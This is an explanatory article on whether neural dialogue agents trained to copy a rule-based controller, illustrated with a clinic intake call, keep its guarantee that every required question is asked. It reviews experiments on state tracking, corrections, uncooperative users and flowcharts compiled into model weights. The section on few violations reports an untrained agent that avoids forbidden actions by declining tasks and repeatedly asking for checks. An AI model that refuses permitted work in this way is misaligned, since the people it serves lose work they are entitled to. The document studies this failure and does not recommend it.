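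*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems into four classes. In the easiest, a program sets each variable only once. In the next, it can overwrite a variable with a new value. The two hardest classes involve updating a variable from its own old value (adding 5 to x) and swapping variables. By these definitions, the clinic's record belongs to the easiest class, because a closed item never reopens and the attempt counts only go up. A controller that lets callers correct earlier answers needs the second class. Earlier proofs show that an idealised transformer can solve every problem in the easiest class at any length.

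Trained transformers fall short of this. In the benchmark's own tests, small transformers (275 million parameters) trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments learned the two easier classes well at those lengths. On longer sequences, transformers without position encoding (a signal that marks word order) got worse immediately, while those with a common type of encoding stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length. A recurrent architecture, which updates a stored state after each input, stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments.

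In the clinic, the longest calls are those with the most evasive callers. If callers give an unclear reply one time in ten, the average call has between five and six questions, and only one call in ten billion has all fifteen. The student's training data will therefore almost never include the longest calls. However, fifteen questions is less than three times the average, and the better transformers easily handled that increase in length.

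Large commercial models are much stronger. Four of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on both of the easier classes and fell to chance only on the harder ones, with inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than a clinic call. But developers often choose small students to save money, and small pretrained models solved nearly all the easiest problems in one text format but did little better than chance when the same problems appeared as spreadsheet cells. A student could similarly keep track of the allergy question in one phrasing and lose track of it in another.

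Transformers can also learn separate methods for different lengths instead of one general rule. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained models to add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. With division by 5 and up to ten numbers, a transformer that had to handle every length needed about three and a half times as many examples as separate models for each length combined, even though it wrote out its running totals. The task is harder than the clinic's because every number changes the answer, so a student probably needs far less data to learn a checklist. Still, training on short calls may teach it less about long ones than a developer would expect.

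Writing out intermediate results made each task much easier to learn. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that, with up to twenty numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples to learn the task if it wrote out each running total in turn before answering. When trained only on final answers, it failed to learn the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn certain tracking problems by writing out its steps. How far the skill extends to longer problems depends on their structure.

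A clinic could use this by training its student to write the record before each act, for example "allergies: open, one attempt". The student would then only have to update the last record it wrote. But an error in the record can persist for the rest of the call, and the student can still say goodbye after writing "allergies: open".

### What dialogue models represent before they act

Researchers can look for a record inside a model even when the model doesn't write one down. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) did this with eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used dialogues from MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), a dataset covering 45 services such as travel and restaurants. They mainly used linear readouts, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a fact about the conversation from the model's internal activations. They applied these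 just before the model wrote a database query and at the earlier words where the user had stated each value.

Just before the query, the readouts did fairly well at identifying which slots the user had specified, with F1 scores between 0.752 and 0.808 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms). They were much worse at recovering the values, identifying 18.2% to 31.3% correctly at that point, compared with 96.1% to 99.3% at the user's own words three turns earlier. The higher accuracy there is partly expected, because those activations come from the words that state the value. When the researchers supplied the slot's name, accuracy one step later rose to between 61.8% and 94.2%. So the models seem to look up a value once they have named its slot, instead of keeping a complete list ready.

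This is mildly encouraging for the coverage guarantee, which depends more on whether an item has come up than on what the caller said about it. But the match is loose, because a slot is specified when the user has given a value for it, while the clinic's record also has to distinguish refused items from open ones and count attempts.

Corrected values were harder to track. When a user in SGD changed a value, both the old and new values remained readable at the words where the user had stated them. But a readout just before the action identified the current one only 47.7% to 57.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

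A readout shows only that information is present, so Dokme and Heck also intervened on the models. When they blocked later words from drawing on the user's statement of a value, the rate at which the models chose the right value fell from 47.3–60.5% to 20.2–23.9%. Blocking other text of the same length had almost no effect. In a separate test, hiding the original mention of a value the user had since replaced had a little under half the effect of hiding the mention of a current value. Replaced values therefore still influence what the model does, whereas a controller that overwrites "penicillin" with "latex" keeps no trace of penicillin.

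### From the record to the action

The same measurements helped to explain why models left constraints out of their queries. Dokme and Heck sorted these omissions into three types:

- In a structure failure, the readout shows no sign that the slot is active. In the clinic, this would correspond to a student with no internal trace that allergies are still open.
- In a binding failure, the slot is active but the model favours the wrong value, such as one the user has since corrected.
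- In a deployment failure, the slot is active and the model doesn't favour a wrong value, but the constraint still doesn't reach the query. The clinic's equivalent is a student that represents allergies as open and says goodbye anyway.

Of 687 omissions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 230 were structure failures, 38 were binding failures, 197 were deployment failures, and 222 were too ambiguous to classify. Adding the missing slot's name to the query and letting the model fill in the value repaired 93.4% of the deployment failures, 47.8% of the structure failures and 13.2% of the binding failures. On a Llama model, the same change repaired 48.6%, 12.5% and 3.6%, respectively.

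Deployment failures matter most to anyone who hopes to check a student by examining its internal state. A readout could correctly show in every call that the allergy question has not been covered, and the student could still skip it.

Dokme and Heck used their readouts to build a corrective program, the State-Action Controller, which edits the model's draft query. It adds a slot if the readout gives that slot a probability above 70%, and removes one if the probability is below 50%, unless the user's words still support the constraint. It takes values from the user's latest explicit statement. In simulated conversations with five of the models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, and task success from 27.2% to 37.1%. The program left 96.5% of the correct drafts correct.

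More than a third of queries are still wrong, so the program improves the average but does not guarantee correct queries. It restored 83.3% of deployment omissions but only 13.1% of binding omissions, as expected, because its only input is the slots it reads from the model. Even perfect queries raised task success only to 42.3%, so most failed tasks had some other cause as well.

None of these models had learned to imitate a controller, and Dokme and Heck deliberately left out any comparison that changed a model's weights. Fine-tuning on thousands of clinic calls might produce a much cleaner internal record. A weak readout also doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because when the readout picked the wrong value as current, the largest Llama model still chose correctly 82% of the time. The same method could test whether the activations of a student model trained on clinic calls,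 taken just before each goodbye, distinguish calls with an open item from complete ones.

### When the record depends on something outside the text

Telephone systems routinely act on information that a transcript omits. A speech recogniser gives each result a confidence score, which estimates how likely the result is to be correct. Nuance's *Understanding confidence evaluation*, a manual page for a commercial dialogue platform, describes two thresholds. The system rejects results below the lower threshold, asks the caller to confirm results between the two, and can accept results above the upper one. Two callers whose answers are both transcribed as "none" can therefore get different next questions.

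Suppose that after a caller answers "none" to the allergy question, the clinic's controller asks again in 20% of calls, because confidence was low, and moves on in the other 80%. The text is the same in both groups, so the student has to assign the same probabilities to asking again and moving on in each, even though the correct action differs.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, derive what perfect training produces in this situation. Let x be the visible text, s the hidden information, and q(a | x, s) the probability that the controller chooses act a when it knows both. The student learns

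q̄(a | x) = the average of q(a | x, s) over s,

where each s counts in proportion to how often it occurs with that text. This follows from the training loss. For a given x, the student's average loss is −Σ q̄(a | x) log π(a | x), where π is the student's own distribution, and this sum is smallest when π equals q̄. More data gives a better estimate of the average but can't separate the cases behind it.

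Learning the average was useful in an experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. They gave a teacher model access to a simulated user's beliefs and goals, then used its responses to train student models that lacked this access. The students improved on every measure of personalisation, presumably because what people say contains clues about what they want. In the clinic example, however, "none" contains no clue about the recogniser's confidence.

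The perfectly trained student therefore gives "ask again" a probability of 20% and "move on" 80%. If it always takes the likeliest act, it never asks again. If it samples, it asks again in 20% of calls, but these are unrelated to the calls in which the recogniser was unsure:

| Share of calls in which the caller says "none" | Always takes the likeliest act | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Should ask again, and does | 0% | 4% |
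| Should ask again, but moves on | 20% | 16% |
| Should move on, but asks again | 0% | 16% |
| Should move on, and does | 80% | 64% |

With sampling, the student asks a second question of few of the callers who needed one and many who didn't. If every 20-turn call contains one such reply, a student that always picks the most likely act disagrees with the controller on 1% of turns, so the failure bound is 20% however many dialogues it trains on.

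In this example every caller still hears the allergy question once, so the coverage guarantee holds and the clinic loses only the check on a misheard answer. The guarantee fails if whether an item is required depends on information the student cannot see. Suppose the controller must tell callers from certain states that it is recording the call, and it identifies them by their phone number. If they make up 5% of callers and nothing in the text identifies them, a student that always chooses the most likely act never gives them the notice.

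Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that part of the training loss can't be removed in such cases. This part equals the conditional mutual information between the act and the hidden information, which measures how much the hidden information would help to predict the act once the text is known. In the 20/80 example it is about 0.50 nats, at one decision in the call. A developer watching the average loss over all words is unlikely to notice it, because language-model loss never reaches zero anyway, since there are many ways to word a sentence.

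A student's own mistakes can make the problem worse. On a bad line, the controller keeps repeating questions, so in its transcripts an early repeat predicts more of them. If the student wrongly moves on at first, its transcript looks like a call on a good line, which makes it more likely to keep moving on. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues call this latching in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In their simplest experiment, an expert knew which of five options was right and the student had to infer it from noisy feedback. Under some settings, a student trained only on recordings picked an option at random and was still repeating it after 2,000 steps. Training on the student's own behaviour avoided this whenever the feedback carried any information. In a clinic, such training could help if callers on bad lines say things like "can you hear me?", but not if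 their words give no sign of the problem.

Because the controller is a program, developers can test directly for hidden dependencies by running it on the same transcript with different confidence scores and phone numbers and checking whether its act changes. If the act changes, the simplest remedy is to add the missing information to the student's input as text, in both training and deployment.

Giving the student the original audio may not be enough. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary results for a model that receives users' speech as audio. The model chose the right tool in 96–97% of ordinary cases. When a different speaker gave the same command, it should have stayed silent but did so only 1% of the time.

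Developers can instead restrict the controller to what the student will see. *RAIL* (2026) takes this approach in tasks such as navigation, where a teacher may have a full map and its student only a camera. It limits the teacher to information that both have, which narrowed the gap between them in several simulated environments. A clinic's controller could ignore confidence and ask every caller to confirm their answer about allergies, a rule that a student can learn from text alone.

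The drawback is that the 80% whom the recogniser heard clearly are asked an unnecessary question. Latif and colleagues give a formula for when asking is worthwhile, assuming that the question settles the matter. The chance of error must exceed the value lost by asking divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong action. If having a correct allergy entry rather than a wrong one is worth a hundred extra questions, the clinic should ask for confirmation whenever the chance of a mishearing is above 1%.

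## Experiments with situations missing from the training dialogues

The clinic controller handles a caller who refuses two questions as easily as one who answers all five. A neural agent trained to imitate it may have seen no such refusals in training, and imitation theory bounds only its average failure rate across callers. Some researchers have tested this kind of gap directly by training a model on dialogues that a program or a stronger model produced, then giving it a situation those dialogues left out.

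### Restaurant bookings with hesitations and corrections

In 2017, researchers at Facebook published the bAbI dialogues, a set of restaurant conversations in which a program wrote both sides. In the simplest task, the user asks for a table, the system asks for whichever details are missing (cuisine, location, price range or party size), and the conversation ends when the system sends all four to a database. The system has only seven sentences to choose from, and the vocabulary is 86 words. A memory network, which stores the earlier sentences and looks up the ones most relevant to the latest one, learned the task perfectly from 1,000 dialogues.

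In *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017) created the bAbI+ dataset by using templates to make the users' turns more like natural speech. They added hesitations ("we will be uhm eight"), restarts, in which the user begins the sentence again, and self-corrections ("with french oh no spanish food"). About 40% of user turns contain a hesitation, 21% a correction and 5% a restart. Corrections are no more frequent than in real speech, where they appear in 20% to 40% of turns, depending on the type of conversation.

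The memory network trained only on clean dialogues got 28% of the final database calls right on bAbI+. Training on 1,000 bAbI+ dialogues raised this to 53%, and training on 100,000 raised it to 80.5%. DyLan, a parser built on a hand-written grammar, scored 100% on both the clean dialogues and bAbI+. Its grammar has rules for how speakers correct themselves, so it didn't need to learn them from examples.

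Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández (2018), in *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models for incremental interpretation in task-oriented dialogue*, showed that part of the problem was the memory network. They trained a model that writes its reply word by word and uses attention, now central to transformers, to look back at particular earlier words. After training on 1,000 bAbI+ dialogues, it got 98.7% of the database calls exactly right, so a neural model could learn to handle corrections from a modest number of examples.

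But the model still needed the examples. When trained on clean dialogues, it got only 50.4% of the calls right on bAbI+. Hesitations and restarts hardly affected its calls, but when a user corrected a number, as in "six oh no eight", it seemed to choose between the two numbers at random.

The clean-trained model also made mistakes earlier in the conversation, and these matter more for the coverage guarantee. It got 8.5% of the system's other sentences wrong, each time by jumping ahead to a sentence that belonged later. About 83% of these errors came at the very start. When a hesitation or restart made the user's greeting longer than usual, the model tended to say "I'm on it" before the user had asked for anything. Skipping a greeting is harmless, but the remaining errors, about 1.4% of sentences, came later, where jumping ahead can skip a question.

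Hupkes and colleagues gave the model the correct conversation so far at every turn. The model had only seven sentences to choose from, so a wrong sentence was in effect a wrong dialogue act. Leaving aside the final call, the model's disagreement rate was therefore 8.5% on bAbI+ and zero on clean dialogues. A developer who tested the model only on clean dialogues would have concluded that the copy was perfect. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would have gone back to a skipped question, because it never had to continue from its own mistakes.

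These small networks learned all their English from bAbI, whereas today's agents start as language models whose training text already includes many examples of people correcting themselves. *Found in Conversation* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for conversations in which the details of a problem arrive over several turns. It then tested the model with a simulated user who always gave a false value first and corrected it later. The model answered correctly in 69.5% of conversations, compared with 71.0% on the same problems with a cooperative user, a difference of three conversations in 200. The test used only 20 problems, but a collapse like the one in 2017 would have been obvious.

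Current models do worse the more users change their minds. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks with checkable answers into dialogues in which the user revises or withdraws requests. Average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more outdated information. On another set of tasks, keeping an explicit list of the requirements that still applied raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467, but the models still failed many of the tasks.

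### Users who don't cooperate

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) ran probably the closest modern equivalent of the bAbI+ test in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. They fine-tuned language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on successful booking dialogues between GPT-4.1-mini and a cooperative simulated user, so the teacher was a larger language model, not a hand-written controller. They tested the students with four kinds of difficult user. One asks for things the system can't do, such as reserving a window seat on a train. Another digresses and complains if the agent ignores the digression. A third gets angry at delays, and a fourth sends very short or unfinished messages. All of them still supply everything the agent needs, because the researchers reran any conversation in which the user left something out.

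The table shows how often the teacher and one of the 3-billion-parameter students left the booking database in exactly the right state.

| Simulated user | Teacher | Student trained with cooperative users | Student trained with difficult users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 89.3% | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Digresses | 89.3% | 83.1% | 87.4% |
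| Impatient | 90.7% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 88.2% | 73.0% | 78.4% |

With cooperative users, the student trained on such dialogues came within about a percentage point of its teacher's success rate. When users asked for unavailable services, the teacher's success rate fell by about 3 points and the student's by 30. An overall average could easily hide the student's drop. If 5% of users made such requests and the rest were cooperative, its success rate would fall only from 91.6% to 90.1%.

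Training with difficult users closed most of the gap, although incomplete messages remained hard. Increasing their share of the training data raised success with them from 78.4% to 82.3% but slightly reduced performance elsewhere. The teacher handled digressions and incomplete messages well separately, but its success fell to 76.1% when the same user produced both. A developer who adds each difficulty to the training data separately may therefore still leave out the combinations.

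These figures measure completed bookings, so they don't directly measure how often a student omits a required question. An agent can ask every required question and then book the wrong train, or make the right booking without giving a required disclosure.

A larger student still needs varied training. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model for customer service on equal amounts of data. One version trained on dialogues with a standard cooperative simulator, and the other on a mixture that included more varied users, such as a distracted commuter and a privacy-conscious sceptic. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the varied training raised task completion from 29.5% to 36.4% and cut unwanted actions from 18.6% to 10.2%. The better agent still failed at nearly two-thirds of its tasks.

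Varied simulated users can also make an agent worse if they behave incorrectly. In *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to train booking agents against a rule-based simulator and several neural copies of it. When the copies ran whole dialogues, the best agent's success rate fell from 86.5% to 72.8% because it learned from the copies' errors. Using the copies only occasionally, for about five turns at a time, raised the success rate to 93.2%. All these scores are from tests with the original simulator, so they don't measure how the agents would handle unusual people. The clinic's developer can largely keep the agent from learning from simulated users' errors by having the controller label every turn.

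Interruptions are also easy to leave out of training dialogues. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 voice model configurations by having simulated users interrupt them as they follow a written workflow. The best configuration passed every recovery check after only 70% of interruptions. In one example, a user corrects an email address, and the model accepts the correction but doesn't send the summary that should come next. Some checks concern style, such as not repeating words the user has already heard, so a model can fail one without skipping a step. None of these models had trained on the workflows, but a developer still can't count on a student to inherit the ability to resume a workflow from its base model.

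### Rules that the training never exercised

Success rates don't show which of a controller's rules a student has lost, but Abouzahra (2026) scored the rules separately in *Learning When to Withdraw*. The experiment simulates a purchasing department instead of a conversation, but a deterministic program defines the right decision at every step, much as a dialogue controller does.

The agent begins with several prepared actions, such as purchase orders, that depend on certain facts and permissions. It then learns that a supplier's certificate is invalid, a manager has revoked a budget, or someone has fixed an earlier problem. For each action, the agent chooses one of eight options, including proceeding, withdrawing, resuming and narrowing (carrying out a safe part of the action).

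Abouzahra fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the program's decisions in 3,000 scenarios. This original curriculum covered the rules for withdrawing an action when a fact or permission fails, resuming it after a repair, and narrowing it when evidence is permanently missing. It included no actions with backup support, delegated permissions or forbidden combinations of actions. An enriched curriculum added backup support and delegated permissions, but still no forbidden combinations. Abouzahra trained three models on the enriched version, with slightly different prompts. Every model's prompt included all the rules, so the models lacked only practice with the rules missing from their training scenarios.

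The table gives the number of correct decisions in new types of scenario. The figures before training come from the same Qwen model without this fine-tuning.

| Rule | Curriculum that exercised it | Before training | After original curriculum | After enriched curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't withdraw an action that still has backup support | Enriched only | 34 of 34 | 8 of 34 | 33–34 of 34 |
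| Withdraw an action when the permission above its own is revoked | Enriched only | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 | 26–41 of 55 |
| Keep an action whose permission is independent | Enriched only | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6–9 of 18 |
| Narrow the last action in a forbidden combination | Neither | 5 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0–3 of 19 |

After the original curriculum, the model wrongly withdrew 26 of the 34 actions that still had backup support. No action in its training scenarios had a backup, so withdrawing every action that depended on the failed fact always gave the right answer. The clinic student that learns "ask the next item on the list" makes the same kind of mistake. The untrained model's perfect score on keeping actions that have backups means little, since it hardly ever withdrew anything.

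Results on the forbidden combinations suggest that training can damage a skill the model already had. In a second set of scenarios, the untrained model handled 15 of 21 of these cases correctly. The model trained on the original curriculum got none right, and the models trained on the enriched curriculum got between zero and six.

Training dialogues that exercised a rule didn't always teach the models to follow it. The enriched curriculum contained both dependent and independent permissions, yet the models became better at withdrawing the dependent actions and worse at keeping the independent ones. They seem to have become more likely to withdraw actions in general. The agent also had to report illegitimate messages, such as a fake approval. About 24% of training steps in both curricula included such a report, but none of the four trained models reported any illegitimate messages in testing.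 Abouzahra doesn't know why and hasn't ruled out a technical fault.

These failures hardly showed in ordinary measures. Agreement with the program in new types of scenario rose from 54% before training to 79% after training on the original curriculum and 88–92% after training on the enriched one. In scenarios with forbidden combinations, the model trained on the original curriculum matched 96% of the program's decisions but got the crucial one wrong all 19 times. All the trained models predicted at least 99.95% of their training tokens correctly, and the model that withdrew supported actions had a lower training loss than the models that kept them.

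Each model was trained only once, and the enriched curriculum changed several things at once, so the experiment can't prove that the missing backups caused the errors. That explanation is still plausible, because two earlier models trained without backups under different settings made the same error in 15 and 16 of 34 cases. The evidence that the model broke the rule because training left out the forbidden combinations is weaker, since nobody has tested whether adding them would restore the rule. The untrained model also ran at lower numerical precision, which could explain part of the difference between the results before and after training.

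### Few violations and little useful work

Abouzahra also counted the scenarios in which an agent proposed at least one action that the rules forbade. In the new scenario types that included backups and delegated permissions, an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 31% of scenarios, and one of the models trained on the enriched curriculum did so in 30%. The two models were about equally safe by this measure, but the trained model matched 92% of the program's decisions, compared with 57% for the untrained one, and scored 2.60 for useful work, compared with 1.83.

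The untrained model avoided many violations by not acting. In another set of scenarios, it responded to news by asking for a check in 38% of decisions and declining the action in 18%. An agent that declined every action would have no violations, because it would never propose a forbidden one.

A safety filter doesn't fix this. When Abouzahra passed the same decisions through a simulated filter, it blocked every forbidden action, but a filter can't restore an order that the agent wrongly withdrew. Similarly, a clinic system could follow every ordering rule by transferring all awkward callers to a receptionist. To test the coverage guarantee, the clinic has to count the required questions that the system asked, including in the calls it gave up on.

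### When neural planners improve on the rules

In open-ended conversation, neural copies have sometimes received better ratings than the program they learned from. In *Learning to Plan and Realize Separately for Open-Ended Dialogue Systems*, Santhanam, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained two neural planners, CTX and PSA, on the output of a symbolic planner, a program that uses parsers and linguistic rules to describe what a reply should do, such as give information or request an action. A separate neural model then turned each plan into a sentence.

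Crowd workers ranked replies to 60 messages from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Replies based on CTX's plans had average ranks of 2.34 to 2.38, depending on the criterion, compared with 2.50 to 2.53 for those based on the symbolic planner's. PSA, the other neural planner, was about level with the symbolic planner. Two linguists, who judged the plans themselves, also found CTX's plans better suited to producing a reply than PSA's (39% to 26%, with the rest rated equal). But PSA did better than CTX against the symbolic planner. The linguists preferred PSA's plans to the symbolic ones (35% to 22%) and slightly preferred the symbolic plans to CTX's (35% to 30%, with the rest tied).

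Santhanam and colleagues attribute the neural planners' advantage to generalisation. When the symbolic planner finds no request or persuasive framing that it recognises, it falls back on a generic plan called RESPOND, which made up 52% of its labels in one dataset and 29% in the other. In one example, this led to the irrelevant reply "That is not an exact word", while the neural planners' output fitted the conversation. The symbolic planner lacked suitable rules for many of the messages it received, whereas DyLan did so well on bAbI+ because its grammar had rules for the corrections in the test.

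The ratings show a modest gain in quality, and the examples suggest that the neural planners could respond sensibly to a wider range of messages. Neither shows a gain in coverage, because the conversations had no required items and nobody counted omissions. A clinic could benefit from the same ability without any change to the guarantee. If a caller answers the allergy question in an unusual way, the controller may fail to understand, ask twice more and mark the item refused, while a student may understand the first time. Both would have asked the question, but the student's record would be more accurate.

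A controller's generic fallback can also protect the guarantee. When the clinic controller can't interpret a reply, it repeats the question, which may annoy the caller but keeps the item open. A student that produces a more natural reply might move on instead. Something similar happened in the same experiment after the planning stage. One plan was to ask the other person to find their billing date and names, but the model that wrote the sentence produced only "Okay, thanks!"

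## Experiments with flowcharts trained into a model's weights

In May 2026, Dennis and colleagues, a small team in Melbourne, published the closest thing yet to a direct test of compiled agents. They trained whole flowcharts into language models, then had the models handle conversations without the flowcharts. They mainly wanted to know whether this was cheap and good enough, so they didn't test for a coverage guarantee, but their results still bear on it. A companion study by the same team describes models that looked well trained by two ordinary measures but followed their procedure badly.

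### From flowchart to training dialogue

The team used three flowcharts. In the first, an agent books a trip by gathering the customer's preferences, presenting options and confirming a choice. In the second, it troubleshoots the video-calling program Zoom. In the third, it handles an insurance claim from the first report to a settlement, including requests for missing documents and rounds of offer and counter-offer. Each box in a flowchart is a turn for the agent or the user. At some boxes, called decision hubs, the agent must choose between several exits.

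To make a training dialogue, a program sampled a path through the flowchart and details such as the destination, the budget and the customer's personality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the conversation along that path one turn at a time, using each box's instructions and the conversation so far. The finished text doesn't mention the flowchart. Dennis and colleagues used these dialogues to fine-tune all the weights of a Qwen model. They ran the fine-tuned model with a one-line prompt that described it as, for example, a helpful travel booking assistant.

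The clinic controller receives a caller's reply before it chooses what to do. In these experiments, the path through the flowchart was set first and Sonnet had to write replies to fit it, which could introduce errors. For example, the travel flowchart requires the agent to get the destination, dates, number of travellers and budget before presenting any options, according to the instructions printed in a second companion study, *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026). If a path went straight from the opening exchange to the options, Sonnet had to fit all four details into that exchange. If it left out the budget, the training dialogue would show an agent breaking the rule. Dennis and colleagues don't report checking for such cases.

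The flowchart also offers a weaker guarantee than the clinic program. The clinic program closes when its record contains no open item, which a computer can check exactly. The flowchart moves from gathering details to presenting options when the customer has supplied everything required. Even when an orchestrator runs the flowchart, a language model decides whether that has happened, so the guarantee depends on the model deciding correctly.

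### Paths that training may have missed

The three flowcharts differ greatly in how many training dialogues they had for each path.

| | Travel | Zoom support | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the flowchart | 14 | 14 | 55 |
| Loop-free paths | 86 | 60 | 2,381 |
| Training dialogues | 1,912 | 6,264 | 2,700 |
| Training dialogues per path | 22 | 104 | 1.1 |
| Model size (parameters) | 3 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |

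Suppose the program chose each insurance path independently and with equal probability. The chance that a given path never came up in 2,700 draws is

(1 − 1/2,381)^2,700 ≈ 0.32

On average, about 32% of the paths, or some 770, would be missing from the training data, and another 36% would appear exactly once. This is only an illustration, because Dennis and colleagues don't say how likely each path was. If the draws were independent but some paths were likelier than others, even more would be missing on average. If the program visited every path before repeating any, far fewer would be missing. But the team set aside a tenth of its 3,000 insurance dialogues for evaluation, and if it chose them at random, about 8% of the paths would still be missing from the training data.

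A path missing from the training data may do no harm, because paths share boxes and arrows, and the data can still contain each of those many times. The omission matters when the right action depends on something much earlier in the conversation. In the insurance flowchart, for example, an early decision about what the policy covers limits which settlements the agent can offer later.

Counting loop-free paths also leaves out much of what customers do. A customer who rejects the first set of options and asks for another goes round a loop, and can do so any number of times. The travel agent's test conversations averaged 22.6 turns, but the longest loop-free path has only 17, so many conversations must have gone round a loop or left the flowchart.

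### How the compiled agents scored

Each agent was tested on 200 scenarios, with Sonnet playing customers who had preferences and a personality but did not know the flowchart. The customers ranged from specific to vague and from enthusiastic to sceptical. Dennis and colleagues describe no type of customer who refuses to answer a question, as the clinic's evasive callers do.

Sonnet also graded the transcripts from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including naturalness and how accurately the agent used what the customer had told it. For task success, a 5 meant the agent completed the procedure and reached a clear ending, and a 3 meant it got through the middle stages but the conversation then trailed off without a clear ending. Dennis and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success. Since Sonnet had written the training dialogues, played the customers and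 graded the results, they had GPT-4.1 grade every conversation again.

| Compiled agent | Travel | Zoom support | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, graded by Sonnet | 4.11 | 4.50 | 4.47 |
| Task success, graded by GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.16 |
| Failures in 200 conversations (Sonnet) | 11 (5.5%) | 22 (11%) | 18 (9%) |

Sonnet rated the insurance agent almost as highly as the Zoom agent, which suggests that compiling works for a flowchart four times as large. But GPT-4.1 gave the insurance agent the lowest score of the three.

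For the travel task, Dennis and colleagues also ran the same 3-billion-parameter model under an orchestrator, without fine-tuning. Its average task-success score was 3.93, compared with 4.11 for the compiled agent, a statistically significant difference. But the orchestrated model failed in 9 conversations and the compiled agent in 11.

It's also unclear what raised the average. The compiled agent had trained on 1,912 conversations written by a much stronger model, while the orchestrated one had trained on none, so the gain could come entirely from that training rather than from removing the orchestrator. The team didn't test the fine-tuned model under the orchestrator to separate the two explanations.

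### No router, but still wrong turns

Dennis and colleagues also compared their compiled agents with LangGraph, a popular orchestrator, running a far larger model. LangGraph failed more often in travel and insurance. They attribute its travel failures to routing errors, in which it took the wrong exit from a decision hub, and write that a compiled agent "has zero routing failures by construction".

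The compiled agent avoids router errors only in the sense that it has no router. It still has to choose between asking for more details, presenting options and ending the conversation, and it makes that choice as it writes its next sentence. If a customer asks for changes and the agent books the trip anyway, it has taken the wrong branch.

Removing the router also makes wrong branches harder to find. An orchestrator can log which branch it took at each hub, so a developer can check the log against the transcripts. A compiled agent leaves only the transcript, so the developer has to infer the branch from the wording.

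A guarantee by construction would need something like the clinic controller's stopping rule. Nothing comparable restricts a compiled agent, which can produce any sentence at any time. The agents from the team's own LoRA experiments, described below, also had no router. Dennis and colleagues write that these agents skipped decision hubs, missed required information and ended conversations too early.

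### Nobody counted the required questions

Dennis and colleagues didn't count how often the agents raised each required item, which would have been the most direct test of the coverage guarantee. For travel, this would have meant checking four details in 200 transcripts. They say the full transcripts are in their repository, so someone else could do the count.

Task success is a poor substitute for a direct count of omissions. In their study of in-context prompting, Dennis and colleagues print the grading prompt for travel conversations. The judge had to assess whether the agent followed the booking procedure, but the prompt contains neither the flowchart nor the list of required details, so the judge had to infer the procedure from the conversation. An agent that never asked about the budget could score 5 if everything else went smoothly, and an agent that asked for all four details could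 score 2 if it then got stuck in a loop. The true rate of omissions could therefore be higher or lower than the failure rates of 5.5% to 11%.

Sonnet gave one of the published conversations the top score of 5 for both task success and naturalness, even though the compiled agent got the date of a festival wrong. Two friends wanted to visit Japan during a festival, and the agent suggested Kyoto's Gion Festival, which it placed in late May or early June instead of July. The customer accepted, and the agent confirmed a trip built around the festival.

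Counting required items is feasible, and *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) did it for debt-collection agents that kept the rules in their prompts.

### Training a small add-on instead of the whole model

Updating every weight in a model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

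W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices that training can change. Their shared inner dimension, r, is called the rank. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, W contains about 4.2 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 16 contains about 66,000. A higher rank allows more complicated changes and takes more memory.

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) retrained the travel agent on the same dialogues using LoRA at four ranks. The table compares the results with full fine-tuning. A conversation counts as finished if it reached any ending without breaking down.

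| Training method | Share of parameters trained | Conversations finished | Task success (Sonnet) | Task success (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.4% | 95.5% | 2.50 | 3.69 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 2.54 | 3.64 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.7% | 96.5% | 2.44 | 3.48 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 3.4% | 97.0% | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 4.11 | 4.32 |

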